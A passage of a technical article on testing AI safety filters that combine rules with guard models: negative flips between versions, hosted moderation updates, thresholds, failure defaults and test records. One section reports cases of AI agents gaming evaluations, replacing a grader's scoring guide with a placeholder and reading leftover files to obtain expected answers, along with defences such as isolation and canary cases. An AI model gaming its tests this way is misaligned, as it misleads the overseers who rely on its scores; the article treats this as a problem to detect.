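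Repeating only the flipped cases also misses regressions, because many cases that now fail only some of the time will not flip in a single run of each version. Rerunning only the cases near the threshold isn't enough either. In Ma and colleagues' data, 63.8% of regressions were on inputs where the model gave the same answer in all 20 sampled runs. It is safer to repeat every severe case with both versions, whether or not it flipped.

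### The Reliable Change Index

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, borrows a method from clinical psychology, where therapists use the Reliable Change Index (RCI) to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. For a test case, the index is

RCI = (*p*_new − *p*_old) / *S*_diff,

where *p* is the share of runs that a version gets right and *S*_diff is the standard error of the difference. The method counts a change as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

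To estimate the error, Cacioli ran each model ten times per question and repeatedly split the runs at random into two halves of five. The correlation between the halves, adjusted for their shorter length, gives the reliability *r*. A version's standard error is then SD × √(1 − *r*), where SD is the spread of *p* across questions. For Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the errors were 0.058 and 0.062, so

*S*_diff = √(0.058² + 0.062²) = 0.085.

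A change is reliable if it exceeds 1.96 × 0.085 = 0.167, which means two runs in ten.

Cacioli applied the index to 2,000 multiple-choice questions on physics, law, psychology and economics, at a temperature of 0.7. Accuracy rose from 44.9% with Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) to 47.7% with Qwen 3 (8 billion). Qwen 3 did reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254, and among law questions the declines outnumbered the improvements. The median change was 0.9, or nine runs in ten, which is far too large to be noise. The figures for the Llama pair are less clear, because the paper implies 426 reliable changes in one place and 591 in another.

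The index is less trustworthy for small changes. It uses one standard error for all questions, and most questions in this experiment were always right or always wrong, which makes the average error small. Borderline questions vary much more. If two versions both have a 90% chance of getting a case right, their results over ten runs will differ by two or more about 24% of the time. If the chance is 50%, they will differ that much half the time. In the shop's example, the index would show a reliable change for about 12 of the 50 borderline cases even if the update had not affected them. Cacioli acknowledges that using a single standard error is a limitation but reports that using separate errors by difficulty finds even more change. Fisher's test avoids the problem because it uses only the runs of the case being tested.

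Cacioli also checked the results by shuffling the version labels 1,000 times. For Qwen, 95% of the shuffles gave 299 declines or fewer. Tossing a coin for the direction of each of the 560 changes would give the same limit, so the check seems to test whether the changes lean one way, as McNemar's test does, and not whether they exceed the noise.

For Llama, Cacioli compared the index with single runs at temperature 0. The single runs showed no flip on 42% of the questions the index classified as reliably changed, and 25% of the flips they did show were on questions it classified as unchanged. These percentages are error rates only if the index is correct, which is true only for large changes. The index also comes from runs at temperature 0.7. If the shop's live filter uses greedy decoding, a flip that recurs in greedy runs is a real change for its customers, even if it doesn't appear at 0.7.

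### Can negative flips be predicted?

Sheng and Lu looked for signals that predict negative flips without a label. They studied five updates within a model family, such as Llama 3 to 3.1 and Gemma 1.1 to 2, and treated the larger step from Llama 2 to Llama 3 separately. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and ran with greedy decoding. The six benchmarks covered multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

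Some signals, such as a version's confidence in its answer, need only one version. Others compare the two versions. Likelihood drift, for example, is the difference between the average probabilities that the two versions assign to the words of the same answer. Sheng and Lu scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen negative flip as riskier than a randomly chosen case that stayed correct, where guessing would score 0.5.

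The best signal depended on the task. On the larger multiple-choice benchmark, the new model's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85, and adding other uncertainty signals rarely helped. On programming and harder mathematics, adding likelihood drift or a similar comparison helped more often, though not for every update. Combining several comparisons was rarely better than using the best one.

Those scores cover only cases that the old model answered correctly, and those cases can't be identified in a live system. When Sheng and Lu included all cases, the multiple-choice score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Low confidence also marks questions that the old model got wrong, and those can't become negative flips.

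They then tried a fallback that sends the riskiest 10% of inputs to the old model.

| Update and task | Flips repaired, new model's confidence | Flips repaired, comparison of versions | Accuracy change, comparison of versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, school mathematics | 40.0% | 26.7% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, programming | 15.4% | 30.8% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, programming | 0.0% | 29.4% | +1.8 points |

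The gain was clear only for the last update, which had just 17 negative flips, so 29.4% is only five flips. Sheng and Lu call the fallback a proof of concept because they chose the signals after seeing the results.

None of the models in the study was a safety filter, so the findings may transfer poorly. A guard model often returns one of two verdicts instead of a long answer, so when two versions disagree, one of them is right. In labelled tests, every disagreement on a case that the old version got right is therefore a negative flip, and no prediction is needed. For live messages, a disagreement doesn't show which version is right. In the shop's example, falling back to the old version on all 80 disagreements would correct 30 verdicts and make 50 wrong. The study also counts all errors equally, however much harm they do. The signals require access to a model's internal probabilities, and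 comparing versions requires keeping the old one running.

### Training models to avoid negative flips

A team that trains its own guard model can try to prevent negative flips. For image classifiers, Yan and colleagues introduced focal distillation, which adds a penalty to the training objective when the new model's output differs from the old model's. The penalty is larger for examples the old model got right, so training pushes the new model to match the old one mainly on those examples. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the negative flip rate between two separately trained models of the same design fell from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the error rate hardly changed (30.3% and 30.5%). Averaging the outputs of many models reduced the flip rate further, to 1.7%, but required about 15 times as many parameters.

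*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to language models by training an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on top of the updated model. The model being trained learns to match the ordinary updated model where it predicts the next token correctly and the old model where it does not. This reduced negative flips by up to 40%, for example in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2.

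More recently, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues point out in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2026) that adding categories to a classifier narrows the margins between the existing ones, so even small shifts can flip a verdict. During training, they add a constant to the scores of the new categories, which forces the model to learn wider margins for the old ones. The constant is removed when the model is in use. Because this alone would weaken the new categories, the model also learns from its predecessor and from a model trained normally on all categories. On ImageNet, the negative flip rate fell from 9.2% without mitigation to 6.1%, compared with 7.2% for the best earlier method tested, and overall error was slightly lower.

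The shop would be in a similar situation if it added gift-card fraud to a guard model that already recognises self-harm, but the experiments used only images. Even in those experiments, about two-thirds of the negative flips remained, so a team using such a method still has to test for them.

*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) also showed that an updated image classifier can be more resistant to attack on average and still be fooled on images where no attack had worked against its predecessor. Angioni and colleagues searched for new attacks against each version instead of replaying old ones. If the same happens in guard models, testing only with stored jailbreaks will understate the problem, because those prompts were written to beat the old version, so the tester has to search for new attacks against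 the updated model. Angioni and colleagues also propose a training method that reduces these losses of robustness by penalising them directly.

### Updates the user does not control

Customers of a hosted filter can't retrain it and may not choose when it changes. OpenAI says in its *Moderation* guide that it plans to "continuously upgrade" the model behind its free moderation service, and that policies based on the service's scores may need recalibration. The guide's examples use the model name omni-moderation-latest, which can point to a different model after an upgrade. The sample response repeats that name without a dated version, so a log of such responses would not show when the model changed.

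Developers can ask for a fixed version instead. OpenAI's API reference, *Moderations*, lists omni-moderation-2024-09-26 alongside the moving name, omni-moderation-latest, and OpenAI describes such snapshots as a way to keep a model's behaviour consistent. But a team can use the moving name without having chosen it. The documentation page *OpenAI Moderation* shows that any-guardrail, a library that gives developers access to many filters, uses it by default. The names can also be misleading, as in the older text-only service, where "latest" and "stable" both pointed to text-moderation-007.

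Using a fixed version only postpones the change. OpenAI has deprecated text-moderation-007, which means it has announced that the model will be retired. It also retires general models that a team might prompt to act as a filter. *Deprecation notice*, a forum post from 2026, relays an email in which OpenAI gave three to six months for retiring a group of older models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records a June 2026 notice for three image models and their shutdown in December.

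Before the old version is shut down, the tester should run it several times on the whole reference set and store every verdict and score. After the shutdown, nobody can measure how much its results vary between identical runs or find out how it would have judged a new case. The replacement may also lack a setting that the old version relied on, such as temperature 0, which may make its verdicts vary more.

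To catch silent changes, a team can send a few dozen fixed messages to the service every day and record the scores. Scores reveal a change sooner than verdicts, because a new model will probably shift most scores at least slightly, even if no message crosses the threshold. When many scores move at once by more than their usual variation, the team should run the full reference set.

### Resetting the threshold

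A new model may use a different scale for its scores. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, which announced the company's current moderation model, said that scores were now calibrated to reflect how likely content is to belong to a category. In a forum thread on the release, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, a user reported that requests that named no model returned quite different scores from requests that named the new one, although the API reference gave the new model as the default. The user also found that one of the new categories came back empty unless the request named the new model. Code that treats an empty score as zero would allow content in that category without any error.

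A threshold chosen for one model can therefore be wrong for the next. Suppose the shop uses a hosted service to score harm and blocks content that scores above 0.40.

| Message | Correct verdict | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open encouragement of self-harm | block | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Veiled encouragement of self-harm | block | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Question about razor blades | allow | 0.30 | 0.36 |
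| "Waiting for this refund is killing me" | allow | 0.22 | 0.12 |

With the old threshold, the new model misses the veiled message. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 catches it but also blocks the harmless question. No threshold gives four correct verdicts, because the new model scores the question higher than the veiled message. Recalibration can correct a general shift in the scores but not a change in their order.

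The shop should choose the new threshold on one set of labelled messages and count negative flips on another, since a threshold tuned to the reference set would make the update look better than it is. It also has to decide which errors matter more. For self-harm, it might set the threshold low enough to block as many harmful messages as before and accept more false alarms. Each category with its own score needs its own threshold. Matching the old block rate is not enough, because the new version can block the same number of messages while letting through harmful ones that the old version blocked.

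## How should a system of rules and models be tested as a whole?

When the shop replaces its guard model, the card-number rule doesn't change, so its old test results still hold for the rule itself. They may not hold for the whole filter, depending on how the code combines the rule's verdict with the model's. That code also determines what the filter does when the guard model times out or returns unreadable output. Testing the rule and the model separately won't show this behavior.

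### How the verdicts combine

In the shop's filter, either check is enough to block a message. If the rule blocks the dummy card number, the filter blocks it whatever the guard model returns. Exact tests of the rule therefore hold for the whole filter, even after the guard model is updated. Proofs about the rules, such as the proof that adding a rule never unblocks a message, hold in the same way.

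Harmless messages have no such guarantee. The test with the wrong last digit shows only that the rule lets that number through, and the guard model may still block the message. The filter also combines the false alarms of both parts. If the rule wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages and the guard model 3%, the filter blocks between 3% and 4%, depending on how many of those messages both block.

Other ways of combining the verdicts give different guarantees.

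| How the parts combine | Rule blocks the message | Rule allows the message |
|---|---|---|
| Either can block | always block | model decides |
| Both must agree to block | model decides | always allow |
| Model can overrule the rule | model decides | model decides |
| Model chooses which rule runs | block only if the model picks this rule | depends on the other rules |

*The filter's verdict, by what the card rule would return if it ran.*

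A developer might have a good reason to let the model overrule the rule. Suppose the shop's order numbers have 16 digits. One in ten will pass the Luhn checksum by chance, and the rule will block customers who quote them. The developer therefore has the guard model lift the block when a number looks like an order number. If the model mistakes the dummy card number for an order number in 2% of runs, the filter lets it through in those runs, even though the rule still passes all its tests. A customer can also get a card number through on purpose by calling it an order number.

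Letting the model choose the rule is risky because the rule that is needed may not run. Suppose a model first sorts messages into payments, deliveries and personal distress, and the card rule runs only on payments. A customer who pastes a card number into a complaint about a late parcel may not trigger the rule. The guarantee is also lost if a model translates or summarises the message first, because the rule then checks the model's text instead of the customer's. To keep the guarantee, the shop has to run the rule on every original message and let nothing override the result. For the order numbers, it could add another exact check by comparing the digits with its own list of orders.

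*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) extends the "either can block" design to more than two outcomes. One of its thirteen patterns for combining language models with rules, the Fail-Safe Union, ranks the outcomes from loosest to strictest, for example release, hold and block for a payment. The strictest verdict from any source wins, so adding a source can never make the outcome less strict. A source that fails, returns nothing or returns a value outside the list counts as "hold".

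A hackathon entry tested this pattern with an agent that decided whether to pay 500 synthetic invoices, 300 of which it should not have paid. The model alone paid 178 of those 300, the code checks alone paid 89, and the strict combination paid none. If their errors had been independent, both the model and the code checks would have paid about 53 of the same invoices, so they evidently caught different frauds. False alarms rose from 2 of the 200 legitimate invoices with the model alone to 7 with the combination.

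An earlier blind run, done before the team added further checks, gives a more cautious estimate. In that run, the combination paid 29 of 600 invoices that it should have held, compared with 337 for the model and 174 for the code. Handschuh and colleagues took all these numbers from the entrants' result files and did not rerun the experiments. The test measured payment decisions, which resemble a filter's verdicts but involve no harmful messages.

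Handschuh and colleagues advise against this pattern where the stricter outcome is itself harmful, as when a system withholds an emergency call. The shop could face this problem if a customer writes that he wants to hurt himself. Blocking the message and sending a stock refusal may be the worst response, so the filter should pass the conversation to a member of staff.

### A layered test plan

A team needs several kinds of test because each kind leaves out part of the system, either to make the result exact or to make the cause of a failure easier to find.

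| Tests | What runs | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rule tests | the rules, once per case | missing rules, and code that ignores a rule's verdict |
| Replay | the code around the model, with stored answers | any change in the model |
| Repeated live tests | the guard model alone, many times | faults in the surrounding code, and rare errors |
| Join tests | the whole filter, with a simulated model that fails | failures nobody thought to simulate |
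| End-to-end tests | the served system under realistic traffic | rare errors, and the cause of a failure |

**Exact rule tests.** The tester first runs the rule by itself, as in ordinary software testing. The tester also sends the dummy card number through the whole filter, replacing the guard model with a stand-in that always returns "allow". If the rule passed its own test but the number gets through, the surrounding code is discarding the rule's verdict. Handschuh and colleagues call this fault a Decorative Check, a check that the system computes and logs although nothing depends on it. Sending a harmless message through the filter with a stand-in that always returns "block" shows whether the guard model's verdict affects the result.

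A **replay test** runs the filter's real code but supplies stored answers instead of calling the guard model. FrameX, the rule engine that Handschuh and colleagues use, has this built in. It stores every model answer with the date, the model and the full request, and returns that answer to any identical request from the rules until someone asks for a fresh one.

Suppose the shop stores ten answers for each of its 500 test messages, and a developer then rewrites the code that reads them. The tester can run all 5,000 stored answers through the new code. The noise floor is zero, so a single changed verdict proves that the new code treats that answer differently. A typical mistake is to search the answer for the word "safe", which also occurs in "unsafe". Handschuh and colleagues warn of the same mistake in a program about university admissions, where "not admitted" contains "admitted".

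Replay tests use recorded model answers, so they can't detect a change in the model. If the provider replaces the guard model on Monday, Tuesday's test still passes using last month's answers, while the live filter may be letting through messages it used to block. Passing replay tests is therefore evidence only about the code. The same limit applies to the catalogue's example, the Fail-Safe Union program. Handschuh and colleagues checked it only against recorded answers, which supports its logic but does not show that a model would recognise a fraudulent payment.

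A changed prompt causes a similar problem if the test looks up stored answers by the customer's message alone, because it then pairs the new prompt with answers to the old one. Matching the full request avoids this, but the new request has no stored answer. The test software should report that the case needs a new recording, because if it skipped the case, the suite would pass with fewer tests. When the tester records new answers, the expected verdicts have to stay as they were. If the software also took those from the new recordings, it would treat every regression as correct.

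**Repeated live tests** call the guard model, and the tester applies the decision rules for repeated runs to the results. These tests should bypass the card rule. If a message with both a card number and encouragement of self-harm goes through the whole filter, the card rule blocks it whatever the guard model's output, so the tester learns nothing about the model. Testing the model alone also shows the tester the model's scores, which the filter's final verdict doesn't include.

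**Join tests.** Here the tester replaces the guard model with a program that fails in a chosen way, and checks what the filter does.

| Simulated failure | What the shop's filter should do | Mistake that the test can expose |
|---|---|---|
| No answer within the time limit | block and alert staff | silence counts as "allow" |
| Model service unreachable | apply the card rule, then block and alert staff | the error stops the program before the card rule runs |
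| Answer in the wrong format | block, alert staff and store the answer | a default verdict replaces the missing one |
| Score missing for one category | block and alert staff | a missing score counts as zero |
| Rule blocks, model allows | block | the later verdict overwrites the earlier one |
| "Allow" arrives after the time limit | keep the block | the late answer releases the message |

Such mistakes occurred in the hackathon that Handschuh and colleagues describe, where one system recorded an unreachable model as "yes" and another recorded an answer in the wrong format as "clean". They recommend that a system distinguish four results: a failed call, an unreadable answer, a judgment of "unclear" and a question that the rules can't decide. All four may lead the shop's filter to block, but the log has to show which one occurred because a rise in failed calls needs a different fix from a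 rise in unclear judgments.

A wrong default can let through more harmful messages than the model's own errors do. Suppose the guard model misses 1% of harmful messages and times out on 2% of calls at busy times. If the filter allows messages after a timeout, it misses nearly 3% of harmful messages at those times. Repeated live tests on a quiet server would show only the 1%.

Handschuh and colleagues also describe a defensible alternative to blocking everything during an outage, in which a failed call leaves the rules' verdict in force. It suits cases where stopping all traffic would do more harm than the content the rules alone would miss. The outcome should then state that the model was absent. For the shop, this variant would keep the chatbot running and card numbers blocked, but nothing would catch encouragement of self-harm until the model returned. The team has to choose how the system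 handles outages in advance and test that choice, because otherwise the programming language's error handling will determine what happens.

**End-to-end tests** send messages through the chatbot as a customer would, with the same servers, gateway and batching. They can reveal a gateway that ignores the temperature setting, a component that cuts off long messages before they reach the filter, or a filter that checks the customer's messages but not the chatbot's replies. Realistic traffic matters because batch size can change the result of a near-tie. A failure in these tests does little to identify its cause, so the tester goes back to the narrower tests to find it. For example, if replay and the join tests pass but the guard model now answers differently, the model or the way it runs has changed.

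### When to run which tests

Zhou divides a regulated product into three parts: the guardrails that enforce policy, the code that builds prompts and retrieves documents, and the surrounding application with its screens and logs. Unit tests of the guardrail functions run on every code change. Larger batches of tests run before release, and some tests continue to run on the live system. Attacks that testers discover become permanent regression tests.

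Zhou suggests saving effort by matching the amount of testing to the size of the change. A new provider would trigger the full regression suite and a new search for attacks, while a minor prompt edit might need only part of the suite. Running part of the suite is reasonable for a change to a chatbot's tone, but any edit to the prompt of the shop's guard model should trigger all the model's live tests. A change to the card rule alone needs only the rule tests, replay and a few end-to-end cases. Zhou offers the framework as design advice and acknowledges that nobody has evaluated it across several organisations.

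### Does adding rules improve the results?

Handschuh and colleagues compared hybrid systems with a model alone in several experiments, fixing the designs and criteria in advance. One experiment used synthetic intake interviews. In the hybrid version, rules determined each question and the decision, and the model only interpreted the answers. In the other version, a reasoning model had all the rules in its prompt and applied them itself.

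| Task | Model alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews of up to 48 questions | at least 58 of 60 correct | 60 of 60 |
| Interviews of 64 questions | 39 of 60 | all correct |
| Interviews of 96 questions | 31 of 60 | all correct |
| Complete lists drawn from 100 agreements | 0 of 6 | 10 of 10 |
| Extracting facts with a small open model | 60% | 45% |

The hybrid helped when the model would otherwise have had to apply many rules or count many items. Of the model's 50 errors in the two longest kinds of interview, 45 were on the unsafe side. With fewer rules, the hybrid helped little or not at all. On a simple review of five documents, the model alone was right in all 12 runs and cost 0.28 cents per case, compared with 0.72 cents for the hybrid.

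The last row of the table shows that a rule can make a system worse. The hybrid accepted a fact only if the model supplied a word-for-word quotation from the document. The small model often found the right value but quoted the document inexactly, so the rule rejected correct answers. Tests of the rule alone would not have found this problem, because the rule worked as intended. Finding it requires testing the rule with the real model.

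Most of these measurements come from synthetic tasks and one family of models, and the researchers used their own engine. None come from a safety filter. They suggest that the shop, with one rule and one guard model, should not expect the combination to classify difficult messages better. The card rule is worth keeping because its result on card numbers is exact and it keeps working when the guard model changes.

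### When a model edits the filter's prompt

Some teams let one language model rewrite another's prompt and keep whichever version scores best. A team could improve its guard model's policy text this way. It would then use its regression test to choose which version to keep, as well as to evaluate the new one.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports failures in such loops for contract review, compliance checks and ratings of code quality. In an early prototype, the optimising model replaced a grader's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The grader's replies then contained no scores, and the code that read them silently entered a 3 out of 5 each time. Because human ratings clustered near 3, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system adopted the broken prompt. A team whose code reads unusable answers as "allow" could also adopt a broken prompt,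 because it would eliminate all false alarms and so might raise accuracy on a reference set of mostly harmless messages.

In response, Wahi built five layers of checks whose decisions come from code:

1. The system under test runs in an isolated environment without access to earlier results.
2. The models that diagnose faults and draft changes have no tools and no memory between rounds.
3. Code checks each proposed change, for example for too many edits or a broken output format, and a model reviewer can't overrule a rejection.
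4. The optimising model never sees a fixed part of the test cases.
5. The suite includes "canary" cases that no honest system can pass, so a perfect score signals cheating.

Isolating the environment has the clearest measured effect. When agents could read files left over from earlier tests, they found the expected answers and scored 47 out of 47 on a contract suite. Without that access, the same agents scored 68.1%. The canary idea came from a case in this suite that happened to have a nonsensical expected answer, which the agents with access passed.

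A canary needs adapting for a filter that only allows or blocks, because such a filter can match a wrong label by accident. The shop could add ten obviously harmless messages to the test set with the label "block". A filter that blocked most of them but allowed similar messages correctly labelled "allow" would probably have learned the test labels, perhaps because someone had copied test cases into its prompt. The tester would have to leave these ten messages out of the accuracy figures.

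Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals over roughly 50 rounds of optimisation. This is a case report without a comparison run that omitted the checks, and the count overstates what the checks prevented. Two rejections occurred because the optimising model's instructions allowed three new examples per round while the code allowed one. The count also includes the placeholder incident, although Wahi writes elsewhere that the automatic gate let that prompt through and a person found the problem. Six of the 13 were changes that passed both the code checks and the model reviewer but then lowered the test score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the test suite, which is ordinary regression testing, caught more bad changes than any other check.

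Chance alone could trigger a reversal after a small drop in the pass rate, though it would not explain a fall to 33.3%. The system undoes a change if the rate falls at all in a single run, and Wahi reports that rerunning an unchanged suite typically moved the result by up to one case. In the smallest suite, which had nine cases, one case is worth 11 percentage points.

Wahi also describes failures that no code check resolves. Code checks catch only the faults that somebody listed, and a model grader may treat a stray semicolon as more serious than an illegal contract term, or reject a correct explanation because it uses different words. The reviewer that approves changes is also a language model, and it allows up to three attempts, during which the optimising model can learn what this reviewer accepts instead of what works.

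A mismatch like the one over examples can also occur in hybrid filters. The shop may state its rule on card numbers both in code and in the guard model's policy text. If someone changes only one, the two parts will apply different policies without any error message. A test can compare the two, or a script can generate both from one source.

### Checking the result instead of the process

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, propose letting a model vary freely inside a bounded part of a process, which they call a controlled variation space. Nothing it produces takes effect until it has passed an exit check, and the team fixes the conditions for that check before the run. Two results *y* and *y′* count as equivalent if they agree on every property that later steps use:

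*y* ≡ *y′* if and only if π(*y*) = π(*y′*),

where π extracts those properties and ignores the rest. For a guard model that writes a rationale, π might keep the verdict and the category of harm. Two differently worded rationales with the same verdict and category would then be equivalent, and a regression test should treat them as such.

The main example is a coding agent that has to make a payment program reject invalid bank account numbers. Its change must meet seven conditions, which include passing the existing regression tests, using only permitted software libraries and leaving the tests unaltered. Two quite different programs can meet all seven, because the conditions guarantee only what they specify. They do not cover account numbers in lower-case letters, so one accepted program may allow them and another reject them.

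The idea fits the code around a guard model well. An exit check can reject an answer in the wrong format before it affects the filter, but it can't confirm that "allow" is the right verdict, because checking a verdict on whether a message encourages self-harm is as hard as reaching it. Mandl and colleagues advise using models mainly where a result is easier to check than to produce. For effects that are hard to check and impossible to undo, they recommend human approval or no model at all. A shop couldn't have staff approve every message, but it could have them review the few that score near the threshold.

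A safety filter is also an exit check, since everything the chatbot writes must pass it before reaching the customer. When the filter contains a guard model, the check becomes probabilistic. Mandl and colleagues don't specify when such a check can be relied on, and they have not tested their proposal empirically. They cite one experiment by Dhage, in which restricting an agent's steps and validating its output had mixed effects on repeatability. Checking the agent's plan against a fixed format before it could use any tools made most configurations fully repeatable.

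### The record another team needs

To repeat a test, a tester needs to know everything that can change a verdict. In a hybrid filter, that includes the code connecting the rules and models.

| What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Test messages, labels and reviewers' votes | another team may score the same verdicts differently |
| Rules, their lists and software libraries | a library update can change which characters count as digits |
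| Exact model version, or a checksum of its weights | a moving model name can point to a new model |
| Full prompt, policy text and output format | a reworded definition is a new filter |
| Threshold for each category | the same scores give different verdicts |
| Temperature, top-p and seed, and whether the service applied them | a gateway may have ignored them |
| Serving software, number format and batch settings | near-ties can flip |
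| Type and number of processors | the order of addition can differ |
| Time limit, retries and the verdict after a failed call | timeouts turn into different verdicts |
| Every raw answer and score, with its time, including failed calls | nobody can recalculate the results |

The published proposals require less. Mandl and colleagues would store the starting state, the steps taken, the results of the checks and the accepted outcome, along with the exit conditions, prompt, model version, sampling settings and any tool permissions. They do not list hardware, serving software or batch size. This fits their aim of explaining why a process accepted a result, rather than generating the same text again. An auditor could use such a record to find out why the shop's filter blocked a message on 3 March, but it lacks details an engineer would need to reproduce a flip between two near-equal tokens.

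Customers of a hosted guard model can't fill in every row. They should write "unknown" for the hardware and batch settings so that readers don't assume these were constant. The raw answers matter most in this situation, because outsiders can use them to recalculate error rates, count flips and try other thresholds long after the provider has retired the model. They can't do any of this with a summary such as "98% accurate over five runs".

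Raw records can also contain personal data. Zhou recommends tests that plant invented names and record numbers in the system and check whether they appear in logs where they should not. The shop can avoid much of the problem by building its reference set from invented messages and dummy card numbers. If it stores real messages, it needs a way to delete them. FrameX has a function that removes every stored model answer containing a given text, so that a later replay can't reproduce it. The shop then loses that test case and should record the deletion to explain the change in its totals.

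Official requirements overlap with this record but are less specific. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reports that recent European rules increasingly require auditable evidence of technical controls. For high-risk AI systems, that includes continuous logging, robustness to unexpected inputs and human oversight. According to Zhou, the World Health Organization's guidance on AI in health asks for documentation of data sources, model behaviour, evaluation methods and limitations. Zhou observes that such documents state what an organisation must demonstrate but not how its engineers should test. A team could keep all the logs these documents require and still omit the batch size or the number of repeats.

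The US Food and Drug Administration's draft definition of reproducibility is more helpful here. Under it, the shop should record which, if any, of the server, day and model version differed in a second run.

A deployment system can enforce part of this automatically. Nirujan and colleagues describe pipelines that turn requirements into machine-readable rules and block any model that misses a safety threshold or whose origin can't be verified. The shop could block any release whose record lacks a prompt version or whose live tests are older than the current model. This gate is a rule-based check, so exact tests can cover it.

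There is little evidence yet on how well these mechanisms work in practice. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of responsible AI in machine-learning operations, the work of deploying, monitoring and updating models. Many propose an architecture or a prototype, but fewer evaluate one in realistic production or over a long period. Most mechanisms cover one part of the process, such as detecting drift or documenting a dataset, and rarely link the live system's behavior to the record of how the model was developed. Selecting the studies took a good deal of judgment. Two reviewers independently decided which full texts to include, but their agreement was low (Cohen's kappa of 0.28), and they settled the disagreements by discussion.
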